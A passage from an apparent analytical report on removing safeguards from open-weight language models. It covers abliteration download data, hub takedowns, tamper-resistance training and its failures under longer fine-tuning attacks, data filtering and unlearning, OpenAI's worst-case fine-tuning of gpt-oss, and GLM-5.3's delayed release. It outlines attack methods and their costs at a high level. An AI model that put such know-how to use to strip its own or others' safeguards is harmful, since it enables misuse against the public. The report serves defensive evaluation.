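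Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, though. Hugging Face doesn't publish the number of users behind a count, and someone who runs a model on a new rented machine each day may download it each time. Hugging Face notes that automated systems inflate the counts for small models. If the 200,000 downloads in the example came from 10,000 people, the cost would be 12 cents per person. A count can also understate the number of users, because one downloaded copy can serve thousands of people through an app.

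Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the 8,608 repositories, with no data for about a tenth of them. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million by itself. The totals in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* are a poor measure of demand for models that someone has stripped of safeguards, because seven of the ten most downloaded models on its list are original releases by the developers Mistral and EleutherAI. Those seven account for about 40 percent of all the downloads that Lin and colleagues counted. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had nearly 20 million downloads and never had safeguards to remove.

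A few accounts supply most of the downloads. In Sokhansanj's data, one account had 21.5 percent of them, the top five had 60.6 percent and the top 20 had 85.8 percent. (In the paper's abstract, the 60 percent figure is for the top 5 percent of accounts, but in the results it is for the top five accounts.) Sokhansanj suggests that making a reliable modified model takes expertise, and that users prefer accounts with a reputation.

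That explanation may overstate the role of skill. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had removed a model's refusals, and 61 percent of them had done it once. The largest account in both studies mainly compresses other people's models, often on request, which requires no knowledge of how to remove refusals. Downloads are also concentrated on the hub as a whole, where the 200 most popular models get about half of them. The concentration probably has more to do with how people find models than with how hard it is to make one.

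### How soon the first copy appears

An auditor who forecasts when the first modified copy of a model will appear needs data on how long this took for earlier models. The auditor could calculate these delays from repository creation dates and developers' release announcements, but Sokhansanj and 10a Labs report only totals by month or quarter. Sokhansanj noticed that the number of modified models jumped after major releases such as Llama 2. This suggests delays of weeks rather than years, but it is too coarse to test a forecast.

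The first abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 appeared at most about eight weeks after the weights were released, and perhaps much sooner. Z.AI announced the model in August 2026 and released the weights two weeks later. According to Stokel-Walker, the hub had already taken down one abliterated version by early October. The same uploader offers another version and claims that it refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests. That is within the 2 to 12 percent range that Anthropic's researchers reached with their own version, but the uploader chose the test and nobody has checked the result.

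Past delays may also be a poor guide to future ones. 10a Labs counted about 89 newly modified models a month until late 2025, when a program appeared that could modify a model with a single command. Over the next four and a half months, it counted about 338 a month. One account modified models from 72 families in 79 days. A forecast based on delays in 2024 would have overestimated how long a model would keep its refusals.

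A model with no modified copies may still have weak safeguards, because people may have lost interest in the model before anyone tried to remove them. Hugging Face reports that activity around an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

### What the hub takes down

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that a model whose refusals have been removed wasn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes. The rule therefore depends on the model's purpose, which the hub has to judge mainly from what the uploader writes.

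Removals have been uneven. The GLM-5.3 version that the hub took down in October had a name that advertised it for offensive hacking. The hub left up the same uploader's other models, which had labels such as "unrestricted", as well as models from other accounts that were openly marketed for attacks. The makers of one of those marketed models claim to have tested it by producing working ransomware. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others. If it acts mainly on names, uploaders can avoid removal by choosing blander names.

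In 2025, Lin and colleagues found that the hub had marked only 16.5 percent of the models they identified as unsuitable for all audiences. They attribute this to the hub relying on users to report models, and they want hubs to look for such models themselves.

It is less clear how much a more active hub would achieve. 10a Labs argues that taking down an original model does little, because other accounts have repackaged each one 2.4 times on average. But one account skews this average. Its 192 models account for about 1,800 of the compressed copies, more than nine each, while the rest average fewer than two. Many obscure models may have no second copy on the hub. The repackagers are also easier to act against, since three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from the hub along with its models.

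Users also copy models between hubs. Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on at least one of five hubs other than Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users re-uploaded 5,000 image models to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, had banned them.

Moderation still has some value. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the modified model to everyone. A takedown helps most in the first days, before others have copied the model, but a developer deciding whether to publish can't count on one happening that quickly.

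### Who uses them, and for what

Criminals use these models, but the evidence doesn't show how much harm they have done with them. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that mentioned models without safeguards. About 60 percent advertised applications built on such models, including tools for writing malicious code. In the rest, experienced users explained how to run the models privately. The advertisements don't show that the applications work or that anyone has bought them.

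They also identified 52 websites that ran on such models. Sexual role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 sites, while 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site had more than 14,000 active users, and earlier press reports had linked it to prompts about child sexual abuse. These sites are concerning, but few have much to do with the weapons and cyberattacks that worry people deciding whether to release a powerful model.

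Estimates of the share of applications that are malicious vary widely. Lin and colleagues classed 14 of 229 applications with public code, or 6 percent, as malicious, and all 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. They considered most of the others benign. 10a Labs classed 25 percent of 1,643 applications as malicious. It used a broader definition and classed all the others as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Neither figure is good evidence about criminals, who have little reason to publish their code.

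People who want models without refusals give several arguments for them. The developer of a widely used removal program told Stokel-Walker that removal turns a model into an "answering machine". On this view, people are responsible for what they do with an answer, as they are for what they do with information from a library book. The developer also maintains that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Stokel-Walker's article. Woodward agrees that security professionals can use these models to investigate weaknesses in software. Similarly, researchers abliterated a model for criminal courts because it kept refusing proper questions about crimes.

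Sokhansanj's 50 requests included some that break Chinese regulations but are lawful in many other countries, such as requests for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty or a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. A model that answers these still counts as complying with an unsafe request. Sokhansanj suggests that people might be less inclined to remove every safeguard at once if a community or a person could adjust a model's values.

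In 何's account, Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks and stresses that nobody controls a model once it is out. She could be right even if most users are harmless. If 99.9 percent of 200,000 downloads served lawful purposes, 200 would not, and whether that matters depends on what the model can do. It matters very little if the model writes rude stories, but 200 could be far too many if the model can break into a browser unaided.

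Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn. He would like researchers to look for a middle way between models that their developers fully control and models with almost no limits. A model in between might answer a criminal lawyer's questions but refuse to help build a weapon. Anyone with its weights could still remove the remaining refusals, but fewer people would have a good reason to. Those who only wanted franker answers would no longer need to download a copy that refuses nothing.

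## Can training make safeguards costlier to remove?

Training can make safeguards harder to remove, but so far the effect is smaller than the headline results suggest. Some developers harden a safeguard so that it survives later fine-tuning, but outside testers have weakened nearly every safeguard hardened this way. Others keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model has less of it to reveal if its refusals are removed. This has held up better, but someone who has the missing documents may be able to train the model on them for under $100 in computing.

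### Rehearsing the attack

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, hardens a safeguard by simulating attacks on it during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and gave it an ordinary safeguard that disrupted its knowledge of a hazardous subject. They then repeated the following cycle 750 times:

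1. Fine-tune a copy of the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, using one of a set of simulated attacks.
2. Measure how badly the safeguard has failed in the attacked copy.
3. Work out which small change to the copy's weights would repair the safeguard, and make that change to the original model instead.
4. In the same update, penalise the original model for predicting ordinary text less well or for drifting from its earlier internal states.

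The third step is a shortcut. An exact calculation would have to trace how each change to the original weights affects all 64 steps of the attack, which would take far more computing. If θ stands for the model's weights and A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the training tries to minimise:

total loss = λ₁ × average failure of the safeguard at A(θ) + λ₂ × damage to ordinary ability at θ

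The two λs set how much each goal counts. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues set λ₁ to 4 and λ₂ to 1.

The results depend heavily on how the training measures the attacker's failure. Earlier work had rewarded the defender for making the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell, so an attacker who kept going would soon have recovered. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, meaning predictions spread evenly over all possible next words. By the end of training, the simulated attacks failed throughout.

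In the original tests, the defended model averaged 35 percent on biosecurity questions after 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long. The undefended model scored 71 percent, and models with other defences scored 61 to 66 percent after the same attacks. Random guessing would score 25 percent. The defended model averaged 27 percent on chemical security and 29 percent on cybersecurity. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that strong tamper resistance might be possible after all.

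Averages make a defence look stronger than it is, though. When Qi and colleagues repeated some of the biosecurity attacks, their best runs recovered most of the knowledge. The defence also lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects, and from 67 to 55 percent in the biosecurity version.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals than at restricting hazardous knowledge. After five fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get past refusals worked on the TAR model 63.9 percent of the time, against 72.5 percent for the same model with ordinary refusal training. (The paper's text gives 61.7 percent for TAR.) The improvement was modest, and TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Most of the early optimism about TAR therefore rested on its results for hazardous knowledge, which are weak evidence of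 how well it protects refusals.

### What happens when the attacker keeps going

A developer who trains a model against simulated attacks has to decide how long those attacks last, but a real attacker can train for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences, not including TAR, against longer training on four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others are meant to make it self-destruct, so that training it for harm also ruins its general ability.

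The team kept the attack the same throughout and measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points during it. All 72 runs on defended models ended with the model more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. In most runs, harmfulness rose after about as much training as it took in the undefended model, so the defences caused little delay.

The defences did worst on Llama 3.1 under the most aggressive training, where they made almost no difference. All six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

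The best result came from a defence called VAA on the model Zephyr, whose harmfulness stayed at or below 0.07 in every run. But even before any attack, the defended model scored only 0.43 on a set of ordinary ability tests, against 0.66 for the undefended one, and the most aggressive attack left it at 0.38. VAA protected the other three models much less well. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.36, though ability fell from 0.46 to 0.26, so the attacker would still be left with a poor model.

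CTRAP, a self-destruct defence published in 2026, can leave an attacker with only a small loss of ability. On Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 while ability fell only from 0.57 to 0.50, a loss an attacker might well accept.

Each of these runs used a single random seed, so small differences between defences mean little. But the overall pattern is hard to explain by chance, and Zloczower and colleagues give a plausible reason for it. Every defence they surveyed protects the model against a limited attacker, such as one who makes small changes to the weights or trains for a few steps, but nobody can enforce those limits once the weights are public.

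Developers can add newly discovered attacks to those they simulate during training, but only attacks that someone has already thought of. After Kuo and colleagues used abliteration to get past TAR and SEAM, they developed training that also simulates it. This training cut the success of abliteration, pre-written openings and the two combined by 10 to 20 percent.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If a developer can't make a model's refusals hard to remove, they can try to make removing them pointless by keeping dangerous information out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and, for some of them, excluded most documents about weapons-relevant biology.

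The team compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 papers on such subjects. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the main collection. The stricter version of the filter discarded all of the flagged documents. A milder version used a small language model to check whether the flagged documents intended for the last phase of training were really about dangerous biology, and kept roughly half of them.

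Filtering was cheap compared with training the model. It took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU hours, and the checking model used less than 1 percent of the computing that went into training. At the $2 per GPU hour that Vonk assumed for GLM-5.3, it would cost around $5,800. But developers have to filter before they train, so to use it on an existing model they would have to retrain it from scratch.

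The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology. When they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The best safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much.

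This still costs very little money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack takes about 10 GPU hours and costs $50. They treat the model as having recovered by the end of the attack, but O'Brien and colleagues report that it was still resistant at that point. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the $50 attack failed and a successful one would cost more.

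Computing may cost an attacker less than training material. O'Brien and colleagues used papers and accompanying test questions that, they note, had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to put together. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, and find experts, to assemble good training material on a truly dangerous subject. Nobody has yet measured how good the material would have to be.

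### When the answer is in the prompt

A model can still use a fact it never learned if the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models each one with a scientific paper's summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on these questions.

A user could supply papers in the same way, or connect the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little in such cases, because anyone who can find the paper can read it. That seems right when the user needs a single fact, but less so when a beginner needs help understanding and combining twenty papers.

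The team was able to block this route by adding a second safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains the model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. Models with both safeguards resisted answering even with the summary in the prompt. But when the testers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the summaries, all of the defences failed.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This had no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on multiple-choice tests.

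### Why unlearning is different

Unlearning tries to achieve the same result as filtering the training data, but in a model that has already been trained. It can appear more thorough than filtering on ordinary tests, but it is much easier to undo. The usual explanation is that unlearning changes how a model uses its knowledge while leaving most of that knowledge in the weights. Fine-tuning then only has to restore the model's use of it, whereas a model that was never trained on the material has to learn it from the fine-tuning documents.

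When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the hazardous knowledge quickly returned in models protected only by circuit breaking, which also works as a form of unlearning. It did not return in the models trained on filtered data, because the encyclopaedia text didn't contain it.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared filtering and unlearning on models of up to 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and then applied unlearning to one copy of the finished model. For another model, they interrupted training at regular intervals with a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

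Before any attack, the unlearned model did worst of the three on medical questions, so an auditor who looked only at that score would have chosen it as the safest. But matching an unfiltered model took only about 1.5 times as much fine-tuning for the unlearned model as for the model with filtering alone. It took 20 times as much for the model trained with suppression.

Training a new model from scratch to imitate an unlearned one may come closer to removing knowledge than unlearning alone. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, mention earlier research in which a model trained this way performed about as well as one trained only on harmless data. A plausible reason is that the new model copied only the unlearned model's outward behaviour, not the knowledge hidden underneath. Like filtering, this method requires a full training run, and O'Brien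 and colleagues note that it was tested only on models of up to 500 million parameters.

A model that lacks harmful knowledge may still learn it quickly later. The proof by Rosati and colleagues applies even when a filter removes every harmful document from the training data, because the harmless documents can teach related skills and affect how quickly the weights respond to new training.

### Does filtering work in other models?

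Several teams tested filtering again in 2026, but the models described here were all smaller than the 6.9-billion-parameter models in Deep Ignorance. GLM-5.3 is about 100 times larger than the Deep Ignorance models, so a developer of a model that size has to extrapolate far beyond the sizes tested.

Encouragingly, filtering seems to set larger models back further. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, removing individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. These figures measure how poorly the filtered model handles medical text, not how hard it would be to teach it medicine afterwards.

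Rathi and Radford also worried that a model ignorant of a subject might not recognise requests it should refuse. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions. The model trained without medical words refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. A developer who wants both data filtering and refusal training therefore has some reason to filter out words rather than whole documents.

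Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of protein sequence prediction models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability. Under their cost assumptions, this cost about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters, about $15 for one with 650 million and between $47 and $79 for the largest. Most of the sequences are public, so an attacker would pay little for data.

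| Study | Largest model | Subject left out | Fine-tuning needed to catch up with an unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Hazardous biology | About 305 million tokens or more |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 1 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens |
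| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, proteins | Viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |

The amounts differ more than ten-thousandfold, partly because the teams defined catching up differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer difficult questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted the text of medical papers, which a model may do partly by learning their vocabulary and style. Glarou and Jaggi's 20-fold improvement is still less impressive in absolute terms, because by a rough calculation a single data-centre GPU could process 2.09 million tokens with a model of that size in under a minute.

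The improvement grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest, although the largest also used a different suppression strength. If that trend continued to 700 billion parameters, suppression might become a serious obstacle. But that is uncertain, because the filtered models in the same study needed slightly fewer tokens to catch up as they grew, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more.

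### Why code is harder to filter than biology

Filtering training data works best when a dangerous ability depends on precise facts that appear in few documents. Hazardous biology depends on such facts, whereas a model can be rude without specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this difference is why filtering worked for hazardous biology, when other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make a model safer.

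The protein models fit this account. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mainly at those families. Learning about one family evidently didn't help much with another, so a filter could remove the models' ability with a few families without doing much harm to the rest.

Hacking skill is probably harder to separate from useful knowledge. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it, and both rely on a general understanding of how software works. A filter strict enough to remove that understanding would also remove much of what makes the model useful to programmers. Information in the prompt is also a bigger problem here, because a model looking for a flaw is usually given the program's code.

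None of these filtering studies tried to remove coding skill, so this is an argument, not an experimental result. TAR did reduce scores on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity facts from 46 percent to about the level of guessing, but a model could do badly on those questions and still be good at finding flaws in a program.

Rathi and Radford add that filters look for text *about* a subject, which isn't always the text that teaches the ability. A model may also need very little text to learn from. They give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some French from stray phrases in English web pages. Filtering also removes some useful knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models lost some ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, though much less than in medicine.

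### What to test, and how long to trust the result

An audit of a hardened safeguard should test how hard it is to remove. Auditors should therefore measure the model's harmfulness and ability repeatedly during the attack, and run the same attack on an undefended version. Zloczower and colleagues recommend doubling the length of the attack to see whether it succeeds more often, a check taken from earlier research on attacks against AI systems. If the longer attack does succeed more often, the first was too short to show what the defence can withstand.

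When a subject has been filtered out of the training data, a refusal test is nearly irrelevant. Auditors need to remove the refusals and find out what the model can do, both from memory and with relevant documents in the prompt. They should then fine-tune it on the missing subject and record how much compute and material it needs to match an unfiltered version. Few developers will train a second full-sized model, so auditors may have to compare smaller filtered and unfiltered models and allow for a wide margin of error. They should also assess how hard the material is to obtain. If it is already public, as most viral protein sequences are, the developer can't count on its scarcity.

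Past cases give some idea of how long either kind of result might last. Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR in August 2024, and by December Qi and colleagues had shown that small changes to the attack could break it. Deep Ignorance appeared in August 2025, and in October 2026 Rosati and colleagues reported that rewriting the weights removed most of the filtered model's advantage. Two cases are too few for a forecast, and an unpopular defence may last longer because nobody examines it.

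A new method can remove a hardened safeguard at any time, even if the safeguard did well in earlier tests. Protection that relies on the model lacking certain knowledge should last longer where the material needed to teach it is scarce. That protection ends once somebody shares a good collection of the material, or a copy of the model that has already learned it.

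## What do developers and governments test before weights are published?

Developers routinely test what a model can do before they release its weights, but few have published results for a version with the refusals removed. OpenAI's 2025 test of gpt-oss is the most detailed example. Government institutes have since assessed several Chinese open-weight models, mostly after their release. EU and California law requires evaluations or reports from some large developers, but nobody needs permission to release weights.

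### OpenAI's worst-case test

When Google published its Gemma models and Meta its Llama 3 models in 2024, they estimated the potential for harm by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* points out that this tests only the released version, whereas a determined attacker will alter it. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers therefore fine-tuned a nearly finished copy until it refused almost no unsafe requests, without harming its general abilities. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology, and separately at hacking.

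OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far richer than any in the published tests of removal cost. The million dollars is an assumption about the attacker's budget, not an estimate of what removal costs. OpenAI left estimates of what fine-tuning would cost a poorer attacker for later work. Its test measured what the model could do without its refusals, which matters more for a release decision, but not how hard the refusals were to remove.

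#### Biology

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, a model's biological capability is "High" if the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so the researchers mostly used harmless substitute tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol.

One test did include explicit questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it always refused. The fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of roughly 20 percent, an ability that testing with the refusals in place would have missed.

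The fine-tuned model did worse on practical laboratory problems. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), no model reached the experts' score of 54 percent on finding errors in published protocols. OpenAI also built a test from 52 protocols that biologists had used and that weren't available online. Every model scored below 36.4 percent, the cutoff for the top fifth of experts.

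OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below the High level. For the comparison, it used a version of o3 trained not to refuse. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did one point better than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and worse on the other three.

The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, but on most tests at least one of the others came close.

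The comparison was unequal because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, used prompts to get past the other models' refusals, and didn't give them the same web-browsing tools. The results probably understate what the other models could do, so a fairer test would have made gpt-oss look like an even smaller addition. But the unequal treatment also means nobody had measured the worst case for the baseline models.

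The conclusion that gpt-oss added little also depended partly on the timing of the comparison. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests, on which the fine-tuned gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Other companies published Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking during the testing, too late for SecureBio to include them, so OpenAI compared them itself and found them competitive with its fine-tuned model. If OpenAI had finished before those two models came out, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger step.

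OpenAI also tested whether limiting the training data had reduced the model's knowledge of dangerous biology. It had cut several biology-related datasets by about half. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut, after training both not to refuse. Their biology scores were similar, so the cut had little visible effect. This is compatible with the more encouraging results in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues removed most of the relevant documents. But it suggests that a developer needs to measure what its data filter achieved before claiming it as a safeguard.

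#### Hacking

Removing refusals didn't change the results of the hacking tests, because the original gpt-oss had never refused any of them. Extra training didn't help much either. On professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions, the fine-tuned model improved by an amount within the margin of error and scored three percentage points below o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model could complete an attack without hints.

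Most of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. Browsing the web gave the model useful information only 4 percent of the time.

An attacker can also retry after a failure. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional puzzles. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

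These results were soon out of date. About a year later, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on a browser in some trials. A worst-case test describes one model at one time and gives no reason to expect the next model to be safe.

#### The outside review and the decision

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. These outside reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the fine-tuning, and could question the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers labelled most urgent. As a result, the researchers added training on faulty protocols, built the new test from unpublished protocols and replaced an outdated virology test.

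OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. One was that every test should let the model make several attempts and keep the best, which OpenAI expected to add little. That is a reasonable guess about the biology tests, because the technique barely helped in the hacking tests, but a worst-case test is supposed to avoid relying on guesses.

The reviewers judged the method, and SecureBio also tested the model, but OpenAI made the decision itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level in biology or hacking, and OpenAI then published the weights. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision and that it also considered the likely attackers and the available safeguards.

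A High rating would have made publication difficult to justify, because the framework commits OpenAI to safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from a highly capable model, and OpenAI can't maintain system-level safeguards on copies that other people run. This is an inference from the policy, as OpenAI doesn't say that a particular score would have automatically stopped the release.

The researchers themselves warn against judging a release only by how much danger it adds beyond existing open-weight models. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every one can pass while the total danger becomes high. They recommend also considering a model's absolute capability.

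Thinking Machines later made a similar comparison before it published Inkling.

### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would not publish the weights for about two weeks. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company wanted the time to complete security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards.

The concern was hacking. Z.ai measured a score of 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in software and confirm that they are real. It gave 83.8 percent for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 was weaker than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks. It scored 54.4 percent on the ExploitBench test, up from 24.4 percent for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, but below the 78.0 percent for Mythos 5.

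In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai describes the model's hacking ability as emergent and says that it developed faster than the company expected. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. But it had not planned for the model to become so much better at exploiting them as well, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

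GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same base model, so all of the improvement came from later training. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after it released GLM-5.2, and an audit of GLM-5.2 would have badly underestimated GLM-5.3. Auditing an early copy of a single model could also underestimate the final version if the developer is still training it, so the test that decides a release has to use something very close to the final weights.

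#### What the two weeks could achieve

During the delay, selected security partners could test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. Z.ai also said that only verified users would get its most sensitive hacking functions. The company had added monitoring of the model's work and software to screen risky requests, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

Of these measures, only the training would still apply to a downloaded copy. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

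The delay may still have helped defenders, even if it did nothing for the safeguards. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more. Attackers can't use the published weights to exploit flaws that have already been fixed. Anthropic gave the same reason for limiting access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws. Those partners had months, though, and two weeks is a short time to find a flaw, fix it and persuade everyone to install the fix.

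Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that this was, to the best of Wagner's knowledge, the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying a model's weights. Wagner saw it as a sign that risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated. The delay sets a precedent, though Concordia isn't a disinterested observer, because it wrote its risk framework for open-weight models jointly with Z.ai.

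While the weights of GLM-5.3 were still on hold, Z.ai released those of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. It has 320 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's researchers later used it to build a working attack on Chrome. Z.ai may have had good reasons to consider the smaller model safe enough, but delaying a release protects little if a cheaper model with many of the same capabilities is already available.

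#### What Z.ai published

Z.ai then published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August. The model card includes results for 16 tests of ability, three of them on hacking, but no refusal rates for either the released model or a tampered version. Z.ai also doesn't seem to have published the security partners' findings.

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the two weeks of extra safety work made the refusals any harder to remove, because that would take measurements from before and after the work. The first detailed public test of removal, by Anthropic's researchers, came a month after the weights were published. The model's Hugging Face page has since shown 410,074 downloads in a month.

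### When governments test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), regularly assesses Chinese open-weight models, sometimes with the UK AI Security Institute. Its reports don't always cover safeguards. In September 2025 CAISI tested how readily DeepSeek's models complied with malicious requests, but it reported no test of safeguards against misuse when it evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. That evaluation covered hacking, programming, science, mathematics and political censorship.

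CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested safeguards. It is dated 8 July 2026, and NIST (2026) published it on 17 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July and updated it in August (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 followed on 17 September, and Japan's AI Safety Institute published a study of the same model on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code.

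| Model | Weights public | Assessment published | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | CAISI, 12 December 2025 | 36 days after |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI, 17 July 2026 | 31 days after |
| Kimi K3 | Due by 27 July 2026 | UK AISI / CAISI, 23 July 2026 | 4 days before |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August 2026 | CAISI, 17 September 2026 | About 3 weeks after |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August 2026 | Japan's AI Safety Institute, 30 October 2026 | About 9 weeks after |

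#### GLM-5.2

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, and the model refused most of them. CAISI also tried 30 publicly known prompts for getting past refusals and kept the one that worked best, but even that prompt tended to make the answers less detailed. On sensitive questions about biology, GLM-5.2 answered more often than American models but less often than other Chinese models.

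The model was much more willing to do practical tasks. It never refused any of the ten that CAISI gave it, which required it to develop working attacks over as many as 300 turns. Unlike the malicious requests, these tasks didn't state a harmful purpose, so the refusals seem to have depended more on how a request was worded than on what the model was asked to do.

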